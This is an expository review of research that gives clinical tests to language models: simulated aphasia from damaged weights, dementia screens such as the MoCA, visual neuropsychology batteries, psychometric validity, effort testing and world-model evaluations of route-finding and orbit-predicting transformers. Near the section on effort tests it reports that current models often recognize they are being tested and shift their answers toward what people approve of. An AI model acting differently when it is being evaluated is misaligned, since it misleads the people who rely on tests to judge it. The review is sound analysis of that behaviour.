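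The scores fell as the damage increased, and they fell further when it hit the chosen parts than when it hit the same number of random ones. In OLMoE, damage meant to mimic Wernicke's aphasia lowered the score more than damage meant to mimic Broca's, while in OLMo the two led to similar scores. Given the prompt "How are you today?", OLMoE output only "Yes" after the Broca damage, and OLMo output "You are not an AI model" after the Wernicke damage.

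Wang and colleagues conclude that damaging the model produced patterns like those of the two types of aphasia. But patients with different types can have the same Aphasia Quotient, so the subtest scores would be much better evidence than the total. The examples of changed speech come from a single question, and a damaged model could give an answer as short as "Yes" for many reasons.

A separate program recognized the intended type of aphasia in 80% to 95% of the texts it examined. However, those texts came from model copies that the researchers had trained on patients' speech, so the copies had learned to imitate aphasia without being damaged.

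The parts that contribute most when a model learns from patients' speech may just be the parts it uses most for any conversation in English. If so, destroying them would do more harm than the random damage used for comparison, whatever type of aphasia the patients had. Researchers could test this by choosing parts in the same way with transcripts of healthy speakers.

The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, just above the cutoff of 93.8, below which a person is classified as having aphasia. A score two-tenths of a point lower would have put the lowest-scoring model in the aphasic range without any damage, which is a reason to distrust the human cutoff on a text-only version of the test.

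### Damage throughout five small models

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged models in many places and recorded whichever symptoms appeared, rather than trying to produce a particular type of aphasia. They used five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion weights. Every layer of these models has two main mechanisms, which together contain seven large tables of weights. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes the information at each token separately. The researchers set a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the weights in one table to zero, then repeated this for the other tables and layers, which gave 2,528 different lesions.

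The damaged models answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, and Gemini scored 112,426 outputs. It also scored 6,000 transcripts from AphasiaBank, a research archive of recorded speech. There were 1,000 transcripts for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

| Symptom | Human transcripts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Word-finding difficulty | 22.2% | 0.3% |
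| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Wandering off the topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Getting stuck in a loop | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The human figures include the people without aphasia, so they understate the patients' difficulties. If the transcripts from people without aphasia were all clear, the rate of unclear meaning among the patients was about 54%.

The loops arose partly because the researchers had the models choose the most probable token every time, which can easily make a small model repeat a phrase such as "The boy is pushing the girl." When the researchers added some randomness and a penalty for repetition in one set of lesions, the loops disappeared. Once the analysis allowed for variation between models, the combined rates of loops, stock phrases and off-topic text did not differ reliably between humans and models. The differences in meaning, grammar, fluency and sound errors remained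 reliable.

Word-finding difficulty is hard to compare for another reason. A person searching for a word pauses, says "uh" and starts again, and a transcript records much of this. A model produces a token at every step, so it can hesitate only by writing out a hesitation. Its 0.3% rate of word-finding difficulty may reflect this as much as any ease in finding words.

Symptoms also combined differently in the human and model texts. Roll and colleagues returned to the 561 texts that clinicians had rated for the earlier paper, of which 306 came from humans and 255 from older models, including GPT-2. Fifty of the human texts fitted the template for a classic syndrome, while none of the model texts did. Most human texts fitted no template either, but 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts and only three in the model texts, which suggests that the difference goes beyond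 the templates.

When the researchers looked for lesions whose effects resembled some types of human aphasia, they found some, so the study does not refute Wang and colleagues. A search through thousands of lesions will probably find a few that resemble Broca's aphasia, even if damage to a language model usually has effects unlike any that clinicians have seen.

Damage to the models' feed-forward components led more often to vague or formulaic text and to drifting off topic, while damage to their attention components led relatively more often to errors of fluency and sound. The two symptom profiles differed by only 3.7 percentage points overall, but the difference appeared in all three model families. Damage to the early layers did the most harm, and damage to roughly the last 30% of layers had almost no effect.

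Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the human brain is organized and are not a general result of disrupting a system that uses language. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from very small models and one kind of damage. In a model with seven billion weights, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. Models trained to follow instructions showed 81% fewer symptoms than versions without that training. It is therefore unclear what kind of damage to one of today's leading models would be equivalent to a stroke.

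### Matching a patient's totals

Researchers can also disturb a model's weights without deleting them. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this to LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts pictures and text. They compared its answers on the 175-picture Philadelphia Naming Test with those of 278 people who had aphasia after a stroke.

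The test sorts responses into seven categories. Apart from correct answers and failures to respond, there are five kinds of error:

- a word related in meaning ("corn" for peas)
- a real word that sounds similar, known as a formal error ("mat" for cat)
- a word related in both ways ("pencil" for pen)
- an unrelated word ("ideas" for a tractor)
- an invented word ("sassd" for a tractor)

The researchers chose one of the model's 40 layers, a proportion of its units and a level of noise, then multiplied the affected weights by random amounts. They ran each of the 4,000 combinations of these settings 50 times with different random numbers, producing 200,000 damaged models. For each patient, they looked for the damaged model whose counts in the seven categories were closest to the patient's.

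For 79.5% of the patients, at least one damaged model matched all seven categories, and for 97.8%, at least one matched six or more. A category counted as matched if the model and the patient differed by no more than two standard deviations of the normal variation between a person's first and second attempts at the test. For invented words, this allowed a difference of about 23 responses, but the patients averaged only 14, so a damaged model that never invented a word would have matched the average patient in that category.

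The size of the search is a greater concern. If each damaged model had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a particular patient, a search of 4,000 independent models would find a match 98% of the time. The researchers searched 200,000. Their models were not independent, so the exact figure does not apply, but a high success rate is much less surprising after such a large search.

The study's baselines do not account for the number of attempts in the full search. When the researchers picked one damaged model at random for each patient, it matched at least six categories for 13.4% of patients. When they picked the best of five random models, the figure was 34.9%. Both are far below the full search's 97.8%, but the full search made many more attempts. A fair baseline would run the full search on invented patient profiles and count how many it matched.

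Yang and colleagues compared real profiles from damaged models with invented ones, using five of each. The invented profiles matched at least six categories for 25.8% of patients, compared with 34.9% for the damaged models. When only five categories had to match, the two did equally well. The researchers infer that the model's errors occur in combinations like those of patients. This is modest evidence, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the invented profiles kept the correlations between categories. According to the main text they did not, but according to the supplement they did. If the supplement is right, the comparison cannot show that those correlations matter.

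When the researchers kept each patient's best setting and changed only the random numbers, the typical result over the 50 runs matched all seven categories for 37.4% of the patients and at least six for 55.8%. These results are a better guide than the headline figure, much of which depends on picking the luckiest run. They show that the layer, proportion and noise level capture something about many patients' errors. But very different settings could match the same patient, so a match does not identify one place in the model that corresponds to the patient's damage.

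The model failed most clearly on formal errors, which made up about 8% of responses at its most susceptible layer, compared with 38% in patients for whom this was the main kind of error. The paper's example, "pair" for a pear, shows why it is hard to compare writing with speech, since a patient who said "pair" aloud would be correct.

The researchers hope that damaged models could become "digital twins" of patients, on which clinicians might test treatments. They caution that they compared models and patients at a single point in time and on a single task, and that similar output does not imply a similar mechanism.

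### Matching the pictures themselves

A patient and a damaged model can have the same total score but fail on different items. Suppose each fails to name 50 of the 175 pictures. If their failures are unrelated, they will have about 14 in common (50 × 50 / 175). If the same things are difficult for both, they will have many more. Item consistency, which helps to show whether a patient has lost a concept, is therefore also a stronger test than total scores of whether a model resembles a patient. Consistency matters in practice too, since a therapist who wants to practice "stethoscope" with a patient learns little from a model that can say "stethoscope" but not "rake".

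Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, made this comparison with 88 patients and about 37 million attempts by damaged versions of LLaVA. For each of 175 pictures, they calculated how often the patients and the model gave each kind of response, then correlated the two sets of rates across the pictures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the patients and the model ranked the pictures in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

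This time they divided the invented words into those that resemble the target and those that do not, which made eight categories. They expected LLaVA's errors of meaning to fall on the same pictures as the patients', but not its errors of sound. Their reason was that LLaVA learns which words suit a picture, but it writes in tokens and has no stage at which it assembles the sounds of a word.

| Response | Did the researchers expect agreement? | Correlation |
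|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 0.50 |
| Word related in meaning | Yes | 0.32 |
| Word related in meaning and sound | Yes | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word | Yes | 0.44 |
| Invented word that resembles the target | Unsure | 0.35 |
| No response | Unsure | 0.42 |
| Real word that only sounds similar | No | 0.11 |
| Invented word unlike the target | No | 0.08 |

Six of the eight correlations were reliable, and the last two were not. The researchers say the result confirmed their prediction, and it did for the six categories where they had made a clear one, but their prediction for the other two was compatible with either outcome. The earlier study had also shown that the model rarely makes formal errors, so the researchers already had some evidence about those when they made their prediction.

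Rarity alone does not explain the failure on formal errors, however. In the first study, LLaVA produced words related in both meaning and sound even less often, yet these errors did agree with the patients'. The split between error types was also less complete than the table suggests. In a layer-by-layer analysis, the correlation for formal errors peaked at 0.27, although the highest of 40 results is bound to overstate the correlation somewhat.

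The six successful correlations may largely reflect how hard each picture is to name. Almost anyone finds a stethoscope harder to name than a ball, and a picture that is hard to name will lead to errors of several kinds. The researchers themselves explain the agreement on invented words this way. Comparing only pictures with equally common and equally long names would show how much agreement remains when general difficulty can't account for it.

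The same pictures were hard for the patients and the model, but their most frequent kinds of error on each picture never matched, leaving aside failures to respond. Patients tended to produce a word with the wrong sounds, while the model tended to produce nothing or an unrecognizable string. Yang and colleagues take this as support for the theory that people first choose a word and then assemble its sounds, because a model without the second stage resembles patients only in the first. The pattern fits that theory, but LLaVA differs from a human speaker in many other ways, any of which could also affect its errors. The researchers propose adding a component trained on speech and checking whether the model then agrees with patients on formal errors, which would be a much more direct test.

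### Comparing brain activity with model activity

The studies above compare what patients and models produce, while Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, compared internal activity in patients and intact models. They noted that models, like people with Wernicke's aphasia, can be fluent and wrong, and asked whether the resemblance extends to internal processing.

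The researchers used brain scans of people at rest and divided the brain's outer layer into nine networks. They classed each network as on or off at each moment, which gives 512 (2⁹) possible patterns. From these they built an "energy landscape" in which common patterns lie in valleys and rare ones on hills. They then simulated a ball moving around this landscape for 100,000 steps and recorded how long it stayed in each valley and how often it crossed between valleys.

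They summarized each set of results with two Gini coefficients, which are better known as a measure of income inequality. The first is 0 if the ball spends the same time in every valley, and approaches 1 if it spends nearly all its time in a few. The second describes how unevenly the crossings are spread among pairs of valleys. For the models, the researchers sorted the internal units into nine clusters, counted each cluster as on or off, and did the same calculations.

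In people with what the study calls expressive aphasia, stays in the valleys were unusually even. In those with what it calls receptive aphasia, crossings were unusually uneven, and people with more uneven crossings had worse comprehension. Both stays and crossings were highly uneven in all four models, which put the models nearest to the people with Wernicke's aphasia. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the models process information in a way that resembles receptive aphasia.

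The human data in this comparison are weak. Only six of the 52 people in the receptive group had Wernicke's aphasia. The other 46 had conduction aphasia, in which comprehension is traditionally considered good. The expressive group included people with anomic aphasia, who speak fluently.

The four models also differ in size and type. GPT-2 has 124 million weights, the version of ALBERT tested has 18 million, Llama 3.1 has 8 billion, and a Japanese model has 13 billion. To get a long enough record from ALBERT, which does not write text, the researchers applied its single shared layer to the same input 200,000 times, which is not done in normal use. All four models are far smaller or older than the systems people now use.

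The study's weakest step is treating the lack of a statistically significant difference as a sign of similarity. The models differed significantly from healthy people and from the expressive group, but not from the receptive group. With so few patients, a test can easily miss a real difference. In the paper's example, the comparison between GPT-2 and the Wernicke's group gave a *t* value of 1.5. If each of GPT-2's 200 runs counts as one observation, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The gap would have had to exceed about 0.8 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

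A study that aims to show similarity needs a threshold, set in advance, for the largest difference that counts as similar, and enough data to rule out anything larger. It also needs evidence that the measure is related to comprehension in a model. One could start by applying the measure to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If that network was also close to the patients with Wernicke's aphasia, GPT-2's position would not be evidence of what GPT-2 understands.

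The researchers acknowledge several of these limits, including the small groups and small models. They add that a model's false statements may come from errors in its training text, whereas a patient's difficulties come from a stroke. They also note that people with Wernicke's aphasia speak less coherently than others, while GPT-4 can make a person's essay more coherent.

### Clinical labels for machines

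Watanabe and colleagues still suggest that their method might one day provide "a certain diagnosis" for a language model. Roll and colleagues are warier of such language. In the paper that introduced the battery, they decline to sort models into types such as Broca's and Wernicke's, because those categories may not mean anything for a system without a brain. In their lesion study, they warn that clinical terms encourage people to see models as human, and that the public could mistake "aphasia" in a model for a medical condition.

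They also criticize studies such as Wang and colleagues' because a match with a broad type of aphasia can hide large differences in how many symptoms appear and which ones occur together. They add that each human type includes quite different patients. Yang and colleagues present their matches with individual patients as a way to avoid this problem, since those matches do not depend on types.

Even the name of a single symptom can mislead when it is applied to a language model. One damaged model, asked which object is used for cutting, wrote "kneec", and the scorer marked it as a phonemic paraphasia, the clinical term for a word with the wrong sounds. In a patient, this error suggests that he found the word "knife" but had trouble pronouncing it. The model doesn't pronounce words, so the label means only that its spelling resembles such an error.

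A diagnosis of aphasia is useful because it predicts a patient's other symptoms. A clinician who hears fluent, empty speech and suspects Wernicke's aphasia expects poor comprehension and poor repetition, and can test for both. A researcher can run the same tests on a chatbot that has invented a book title. If the chatbot can repeat a long sentence exactly and answer questions about who did what to whom, "Wernicke's aphasia" is the wrong name for its mistake.

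## Dementia screening tests given to chatbots

The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) is a short test doctors use to look for early signs of dementia. Among other tasks, the patient draws a clock, names three animals, recalls five words after a delay, and gives the date and place. A score of 26 or more out of 30 generally counts as normal. A lower score gives the doctor a reason to investigate further but does not establish dementia.

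*Age against the machine* (Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz, 2024) reported the results of giving this test to five chatbots. Four scored below 26, and the paper described them as showing signs of mild cognitive impairment. The paper reported real scores but was partly a joke, published in the December 2024 Christmas edition of the BMJ, a medical journal.

The researchers typed the instructions that human patients receive. In one task, a doctor reads out a series of letters and the patient taps at every "A". The chatbots received the letters as text and marked each "A" with an asterisk or the word "tap". For the drawing tasks, the researchers had to tell some chatbots to use ASCII art, which is made of typed characters.

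| Task (points available) | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining numbers and letters in alternating order (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying a cube (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drawing a clock (3) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalling five words (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving the time and place (6) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| All other tasks (14) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
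| Total (30) | 25 | 26 | 25 | 16 | 22 |

Four of the chatbots lost two points for failing to give their location. Claude replied that the place and city would depend on where the user was. Dayan and colleagues compare this to how people with dementia turn a question back on the doctor. A patient who does that may be hiding that he no longer knows which hospital he is in, but Claude's answer was reasonable for a program that nobody had told where it was running. With those two points, ChatGPT-4 and Claude would each have scored 27 and passed.

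The recall task also changes when a chatbot takes it. A patient has to store the five words and retrieve them later, but a chatbot normally receives the earlier conversation again each time it replies. The words are still in its input, so a perfect score is weak evidence of memory. The two Gemini failures are harder to explain. Gemini 1.5 recalled none of the words unaided but produced four or five of them after a hint (the paper gives both numbers), so it evidently still had access to them.

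### Older models and newer ones

Dayan and colleagues wrote that "older" chatbots, meaning those released earlier, did worse, as older patients do. Gemini 1.0 scored 16, and Gemini 1.5, released less than a year later, scored 22. The researchers suggested that this difference might indicate "rapidly progressing dementia". But Gemini 1.0 was a less capable program that had never scored 22, so it had not declined.

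Aaron Sterling and Roxana Daneshjou similarly objected in a letter to the journal that the researchers had not tested the same models repeatedly over time, according to Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows*. Another critic, Aya Awwad, asked why anyone would test a text-based system on spatial tasks when its likely work in a clinic, such as summarizing medical papers, doesn't involve them. Dayan replied that many readers had taken the framing too literally. He wrote that the aim was to show how chatbots differ from people and to question research that presents them as substitutes for doctors.

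Awwad's objection holds for a chatbot that only summarizes papers, but not for one that reads scans. Sterling and Daneshjou's objection is harder to answer, because a claim about decline requires at least two measurements of the same system.

Later results do not follow the supposed pattern of aging either. In *The AI Imitation Game*, Wen (2025) gave six models a text version of another dementia screen, scored out of 22. GPT-4o scored 20 or 21, while versions of the newer GPT-5 scored 15 to 17. Asking the models to think step by step raised scores moderately, so they had lost some points because of how they approached the test.

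*Screening cognitive assessments (MMSE, CDT, MoCA) of eight large language models* covers GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and six others. Each model took the MoCA three times. Claude scored highest but did not get full marks, and drawing a clock and connecting alternating numbers and letters were among the hardest tasks. These models date from 2025, and more capable ones have since replaced them.

A single clock drawing is unreliable, so repeating the test matters. In *Evidence of Cognitive Deficits and Developmental Advances in Generative AI* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro drew a clock with the correct time and got full marks. In Dayan and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 got one point out of three for its drawing.

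### Good at objects, poor at lines

All five chatbots in the BMJ study named the three animals, but none drew a fully correct clock. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025), in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, examined this kind of contrast much more thoroughly. They gave 51 vision tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Twenty-nine of the tests came from batteries used in clinics and research, and 22 were based on psychology experiments. Most of the 1,586 images could not have been in the models' training data, because the researchers had scanned them from test materials that were not online or generated them for the study.

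Published norms were available for 24 tests, and the researchers recruited 60 adults online to provide a baseline for the rest. GPT-4o and Claude each scored more than two standard deviations below the healthy average on 18 of the 50 tests that allowed this comparison, and Gemini did so on 16. If scores follow a bell curve, a healthy person would score that low on about one of the 50.

Some of these deficits may be less serious than they sound. Several tests had only five items, so one mistake lowered the score by 20 percentage points. On a test that healthy people almost always pass, that could be enough to count as impairment. But the three models did well and badly on mostly the same tests, which would be unlikely if most of their failures were due to chance.

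The models were slightly better than people at recognizing objects, even from an outline of a banana or a silhouette of a bear. They were much worse at comparing the lengths of lines or deciding which of two blobs matched a third. The type of question could explain part of this difference, because most of the object tests asked for a name and many of the others asked for a comparison. It cannot explain the results for letters and simple shapes, because those tests always asked for a name. The models named the items as well as people did when they were separate, but much less accurately when they overlapped.

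In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), Storrs suggests that the models learned from many pictures with named objects but few with captions describing the size, shape and position of lines. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports a related explanation from the creators of another vision test, who say that the exact curve of a boundary is harder to put into words than "a red car on a road."

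Newer models still have some of these weaknesses. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested four chatbots on eye charts with the letter E facing in different directions. Their answers were 96% to 100% consistent, but their accuracy varied widely, so giving the same answer each time did not mean a chatbot was right.

*GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine separate visual cues into a whole. On the same 60 items, two people, a very small comparison group, averaged 67%, while GPT-5.5 scored 18% and two other recent models scored 28% and 30%. In the wider study, the best model beat the human average on one type of task, 88% to 71%, but people led on another, 89% to 18%.

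### What a failed item predicts

Few people need to draw clocks in everyday life, but the task is useful to doctors because it requires planning, knowledge of numbers and a sense of space, and people who can no longer do it often have other difficulties. If a chatbot fails the task without having wider difficulties, a doctor cannot interpret the failure the same way. Dayan and colleagues note that chatbots had outscored neurologists on the neurology board examination, which nobody would expect of a patient with dementia.

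Storrs says that a person with the models' scores on the vision tests would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes that can follow damage to the visual cortex. People with this condition usually have trouble recognizing objects too. Some patients reportedly recognize real objects but struggle with geometric or overlapping shapes, a pattern Storrs calls "incredibly rare". The models can recognize a banana, but a clinician who saw only their scores on lines and blobs would probably predict that they could not.

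Construct validity is how well a test's scores reflect the ability the test is supposed to measure. A test can have it for one group of people but not for another. *Comparison of three cognitive assessment methods in post-stroke aphasia patients* reports MoCA scores for 71 people with aphasia. Differences in naming ability accounted for 70.7% of the variance in their total scores. The 26 with fluent aphasia averaged 17 points, and the 45 with nonfluent aphasia averaged 4. The usual cutoff would classify most of them as cognitively impaired, even if their main problem was language.

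The same task can also be hard for people and models for different reasons. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted a test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens while trying to avoid boxes already ruled out. On the harder version with pictures, 11 people averaged 0.88 out of 1 from memory. With a record of their earlier moves, people scored about 0.98 across the versions of the test, so most of their difficulty came from having to remember those moves.

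The models always had such a record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information about the boxes. GPT-5's low score on the picture version therefore pointed to trouble using what the picture showed, whereas a person's low score would have suggested a poor memory.

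### Whether a score means the same thing

Measurement invariance is the property of measuring the same thing in the same way across groups. A simple statistical model of a test item shows what this requires:

item score = *τ* + *λ* × ability + *ε*

Here *τ* is the item's starting level, *λ* (its loading) is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and *ε* is random variation. If *τ* and *λ* are the same for people and chatbots, a person and a chatbot with equal ability will score the same on average.

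The MoCA can fail this requirement in two ways. The question about place lowers *τ* for most chatbots, because they lose the points regardless of ability. The clock-drawing item may have a different *λ*. If a chatbot's skill at drawing clocks is unrelated to its planning or reasoning, *λ* is close to zero and the item barely measures those abilities. Either difference would change what a total score of 26 means.

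Researchers check invariance with factor analysis, which estimates loadings from how scores on different items rise and fall together. This takes many test-takers or many sets of answers, far more than Dayan and colleagues' five chatbots could provide. Most checks on language models so far have used personality questionnaires, in which people's answers usually group into five broad traits. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the loadings estimated from models' answers differed substantially from human ones.

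*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an analysis in which three models tended to agree both with statements describing a trait and with statements describing its opposite, like the patient who says yes to every question. Their answers did not group into the five human personality traits, although a standard measure of internal consistency could still be high.

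Test scores can also fail to predict behavior. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with what the models did in realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behavior, and in some cases models with better scores behaved worse.

These studies concern personality and attitudes, so they don't show that tests of ability fail in the same way, and there is some evidence against that. Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed 156 models and found a general factor, meaning that models that did well on one of ten standard benchmarks tended to do well on the others. Scores on their own adapted tests also rose with general capability. A poor score can therefore be evidence about a model's wider abilities, but that does not justify using the human cutoff.

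*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should stop giving AI systems human tests and develop tests specifically for them. This is sound advice for anyone who wants a cutoff, because a cutoff has to be based on evidence about which scores predict failures in a model's actual work. But the advice goes too far if it rules out using human tests to look for weaknesses. Tangtartharakul and Storrs found a real weakness with clinical tests, even if "impaired" is the wrong word for it.

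High scores require equally careful interpretation. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that a model can complete a visual task without organizing the image as people do. The researchers checked whether models and people made mistakes on the same items, using the agreement between people as a standard.

### Checking whether the test-taker tried

A low score is also hard to interpret if the person was not trying. Someone seeking compensation after an accident may gain by appearing to have memory loss, so clinicians use effort tests, which usually look harder than they are. In a typical one, the examiner shows 50 simple drawings, then shows each again beside a new drawing and asks which one the person saw before.

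Someone who remembered nothing would guess and get about 25 right. The probability of getting 15 or fewer that way is the number of ways to get 0 to 15 right, divided by all possible patterns of answers:

[C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 15)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.003

A score that low suggests that the person recognized many of the drawings and chose the wrong ones on purpose. He may instead have misunderstood and pointed to the new drawing each time, so the examiner has to make sure the instructions were clear. Someone who is pretending may also choose at random, so a score near 25 does not prove good effort.

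A below-chance score is weaker evidence of a motive in a model than in a person. All three models in Tangtartharakul and Storrs's study scored below chance on two tests of matching hidden or partly covered shapes, with no obvious motive for failing. One of the tests had only five items, so a guesser would score below chance on it about half the time. On a longer test, a score well below chance would show that something was leading the model to the wrong answers, but the cause could be a misleading resemblance between two shapes rather than an intention to fail.

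Current models often recognize that they are being tested, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites evidence that this shifts their answers on personality questionnaires toward what people approve of. A model that recognizes a particular test may also have seen the answers in its training data. When Dayan and colleagues showed Gemini a large "H" made of small "S"s, it identified the picture as a Navon figure, a standard test of whether people see the whole as well as the parts. They acknowledged that this recognition might call for different scoring.

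## A route-finding model with good directions and a wrong map

Clinical tests can only sample what a person or a model knows, because nobody can list everything there is to know about even one subject, such as camels. A city's street network is small enough to list in full, so researchers who train a model on routes through that city can check its directions against the entire map.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) reduced Manhattan to 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training example gave a starting intersection, a destination and a route between them, written as compass directions such as "east" and "north". The researchers trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next direction without giving them a map.

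One network learned from the shortest routes for real taxi rides, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. Each network's top-ranked direction was legal almost 100% of the time. The networks' routes between new pairs of intersections were valid from start to finish 96% to 99% of the time. The first network found the shortest possible route 97% of the time, so a passenger would have concluded that it knew the city.

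### Impossible streets and forced detours

The researchers collected 6,400 routes from each network and had a program draw a street map that fitted them. The program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route included a step that no real street allowed. The map from the random-walk network has streets that set off in one direction and run in another, and some that would need a flyover to cross the streets in between.

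Random errors do not explain the network's map, although they would produce some false streets even if the network had a perfect map. Vafa and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

The detour test is closer to what a driver cares about. While a network was producing a route, the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen direction with a random legal alternative, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows how often the whole route was still valid.

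| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest under simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Despite its 69% success rate, the first network seems to have failed nearly every time the researchers forced it off its route. Its test routes averaged about 38 steps, so with a detour at 1% of steps, only about a third of the trips would include one, and about a third of the trips failed.

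The route-finding model probably failed because it had never seen a driver leave the shortest route. But someone with a correct map could find the way from the new corner without having seen that detour before. This is a dissociation between giving good directions and having a correct map of the streets.

The random-walk network handled detours very well, even though the map reconstructed from it was full of impossible streets. A badly wrong reconstructed map is therefore a poor predictor of how a network will handle detours.

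### A formal definition

Vafa and colleagues define what it means for a model to capture a domain. They consider domains with a finite set of states, a set of moves, and a rule that gives the next state after each legal move. In the taxi study, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

Let *L*(*q*) be all the sequences of moves that are legal from state *q*. Let *M*(*s*) be all the sequences that the model allows after a history *s*, meaning that it gives every move in them more than some small probability. The model has captured the domain if

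*M*(*s*) = *L*(*q*)

for every state *q* and every history *s* that leads to it. This definition concerns only what the model outputs. A researcher can apply it without looking inside the model.

A person starts in room 1 of a corridor of five rooms, numbered from left to right, and moves one room left (L) or right (R) at a time. The move sequences R and RRL both end in room 2, so a model that has learned the corridor's layout must allow the same continuations after both. The sequence RR ends in room 3. Rooms 2 and 3 both allow a step in either direction, so distinguishing them takes at least two moves. For example, LL is legal from room 3 but runs into the wall from room 2.

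The compression measure uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. A pair scores 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both histories, and 0 if the researchers find a continuation that the model allows after only one. The measure is the average over many pairs.

The distinction measure uses pairs of histories that lead to different states. Three sequences of up to four moves are legal from room 3 but become illegal from room 2 only at the last move: LL, LRLL and RLLL. Suppose a model separates the rooms by the first two sequences but misses the third, and also separates them by two sequences that do not distinguish them. Its recall is 2/3 because it found two of the three true differences. Its precision is 2/4 because two of the four sequences it used to separate the rooms are correct.

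In principle, a model that always predicted exactly the right set of legal next moves would satisfy the definition. But a model can be nearly right about next moves and still be far from satisfying it. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, yet its distinction recall is zero.

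The table below gives the taxi networks' scores. The second column shows how well a probe could identify the current intersection from a network's internal activity.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest under simulated traffic | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

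The probe could usually find the location in the first network's activity, but for nine out of ten states, the network treated two routes to the same place differently.

The compression test is very hard to pass, which may explain part of this gap. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories, and one disagreement was enough for the pair to fail. Their threshold was 1%, so a direction with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other would count as a disagreement.

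They repeated the test with a threshold of 0.01% and a smaller sample. The random-walk network's compression score rose from 46% to 79%, while its distinction scores stayed at 97% or more. The shortest-route network still scored only 29% on both parts of the distinction measure. The evidence against a coherent map is therefore strong for the networks that learned only efficient routes and weaker for the one that learned from random walks.

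### Orbits without Newton's law

Scientists use a model of the world to answer new questions from little data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained network could do the same. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated series of planetary positions. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

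The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the network had come to represent masses and distances in order to predict orbits, it should have needed few examples to learn this. The researchers gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

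In a larger version, they used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predicted forces. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. For comparison, they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then recovered Newton's law all five times.

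A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so a network cannot work out the force from the path alone. The researchers therefore supplied the true force at two points on each test orbit. The network then needed only the distance to work out the force elsewhere, but it still failed. The strange formulas show that its predictions did not follow Newton's law. The network may not have been calculating cosines, though, because a search for a formula returns its best candidate however messy the predictions are.

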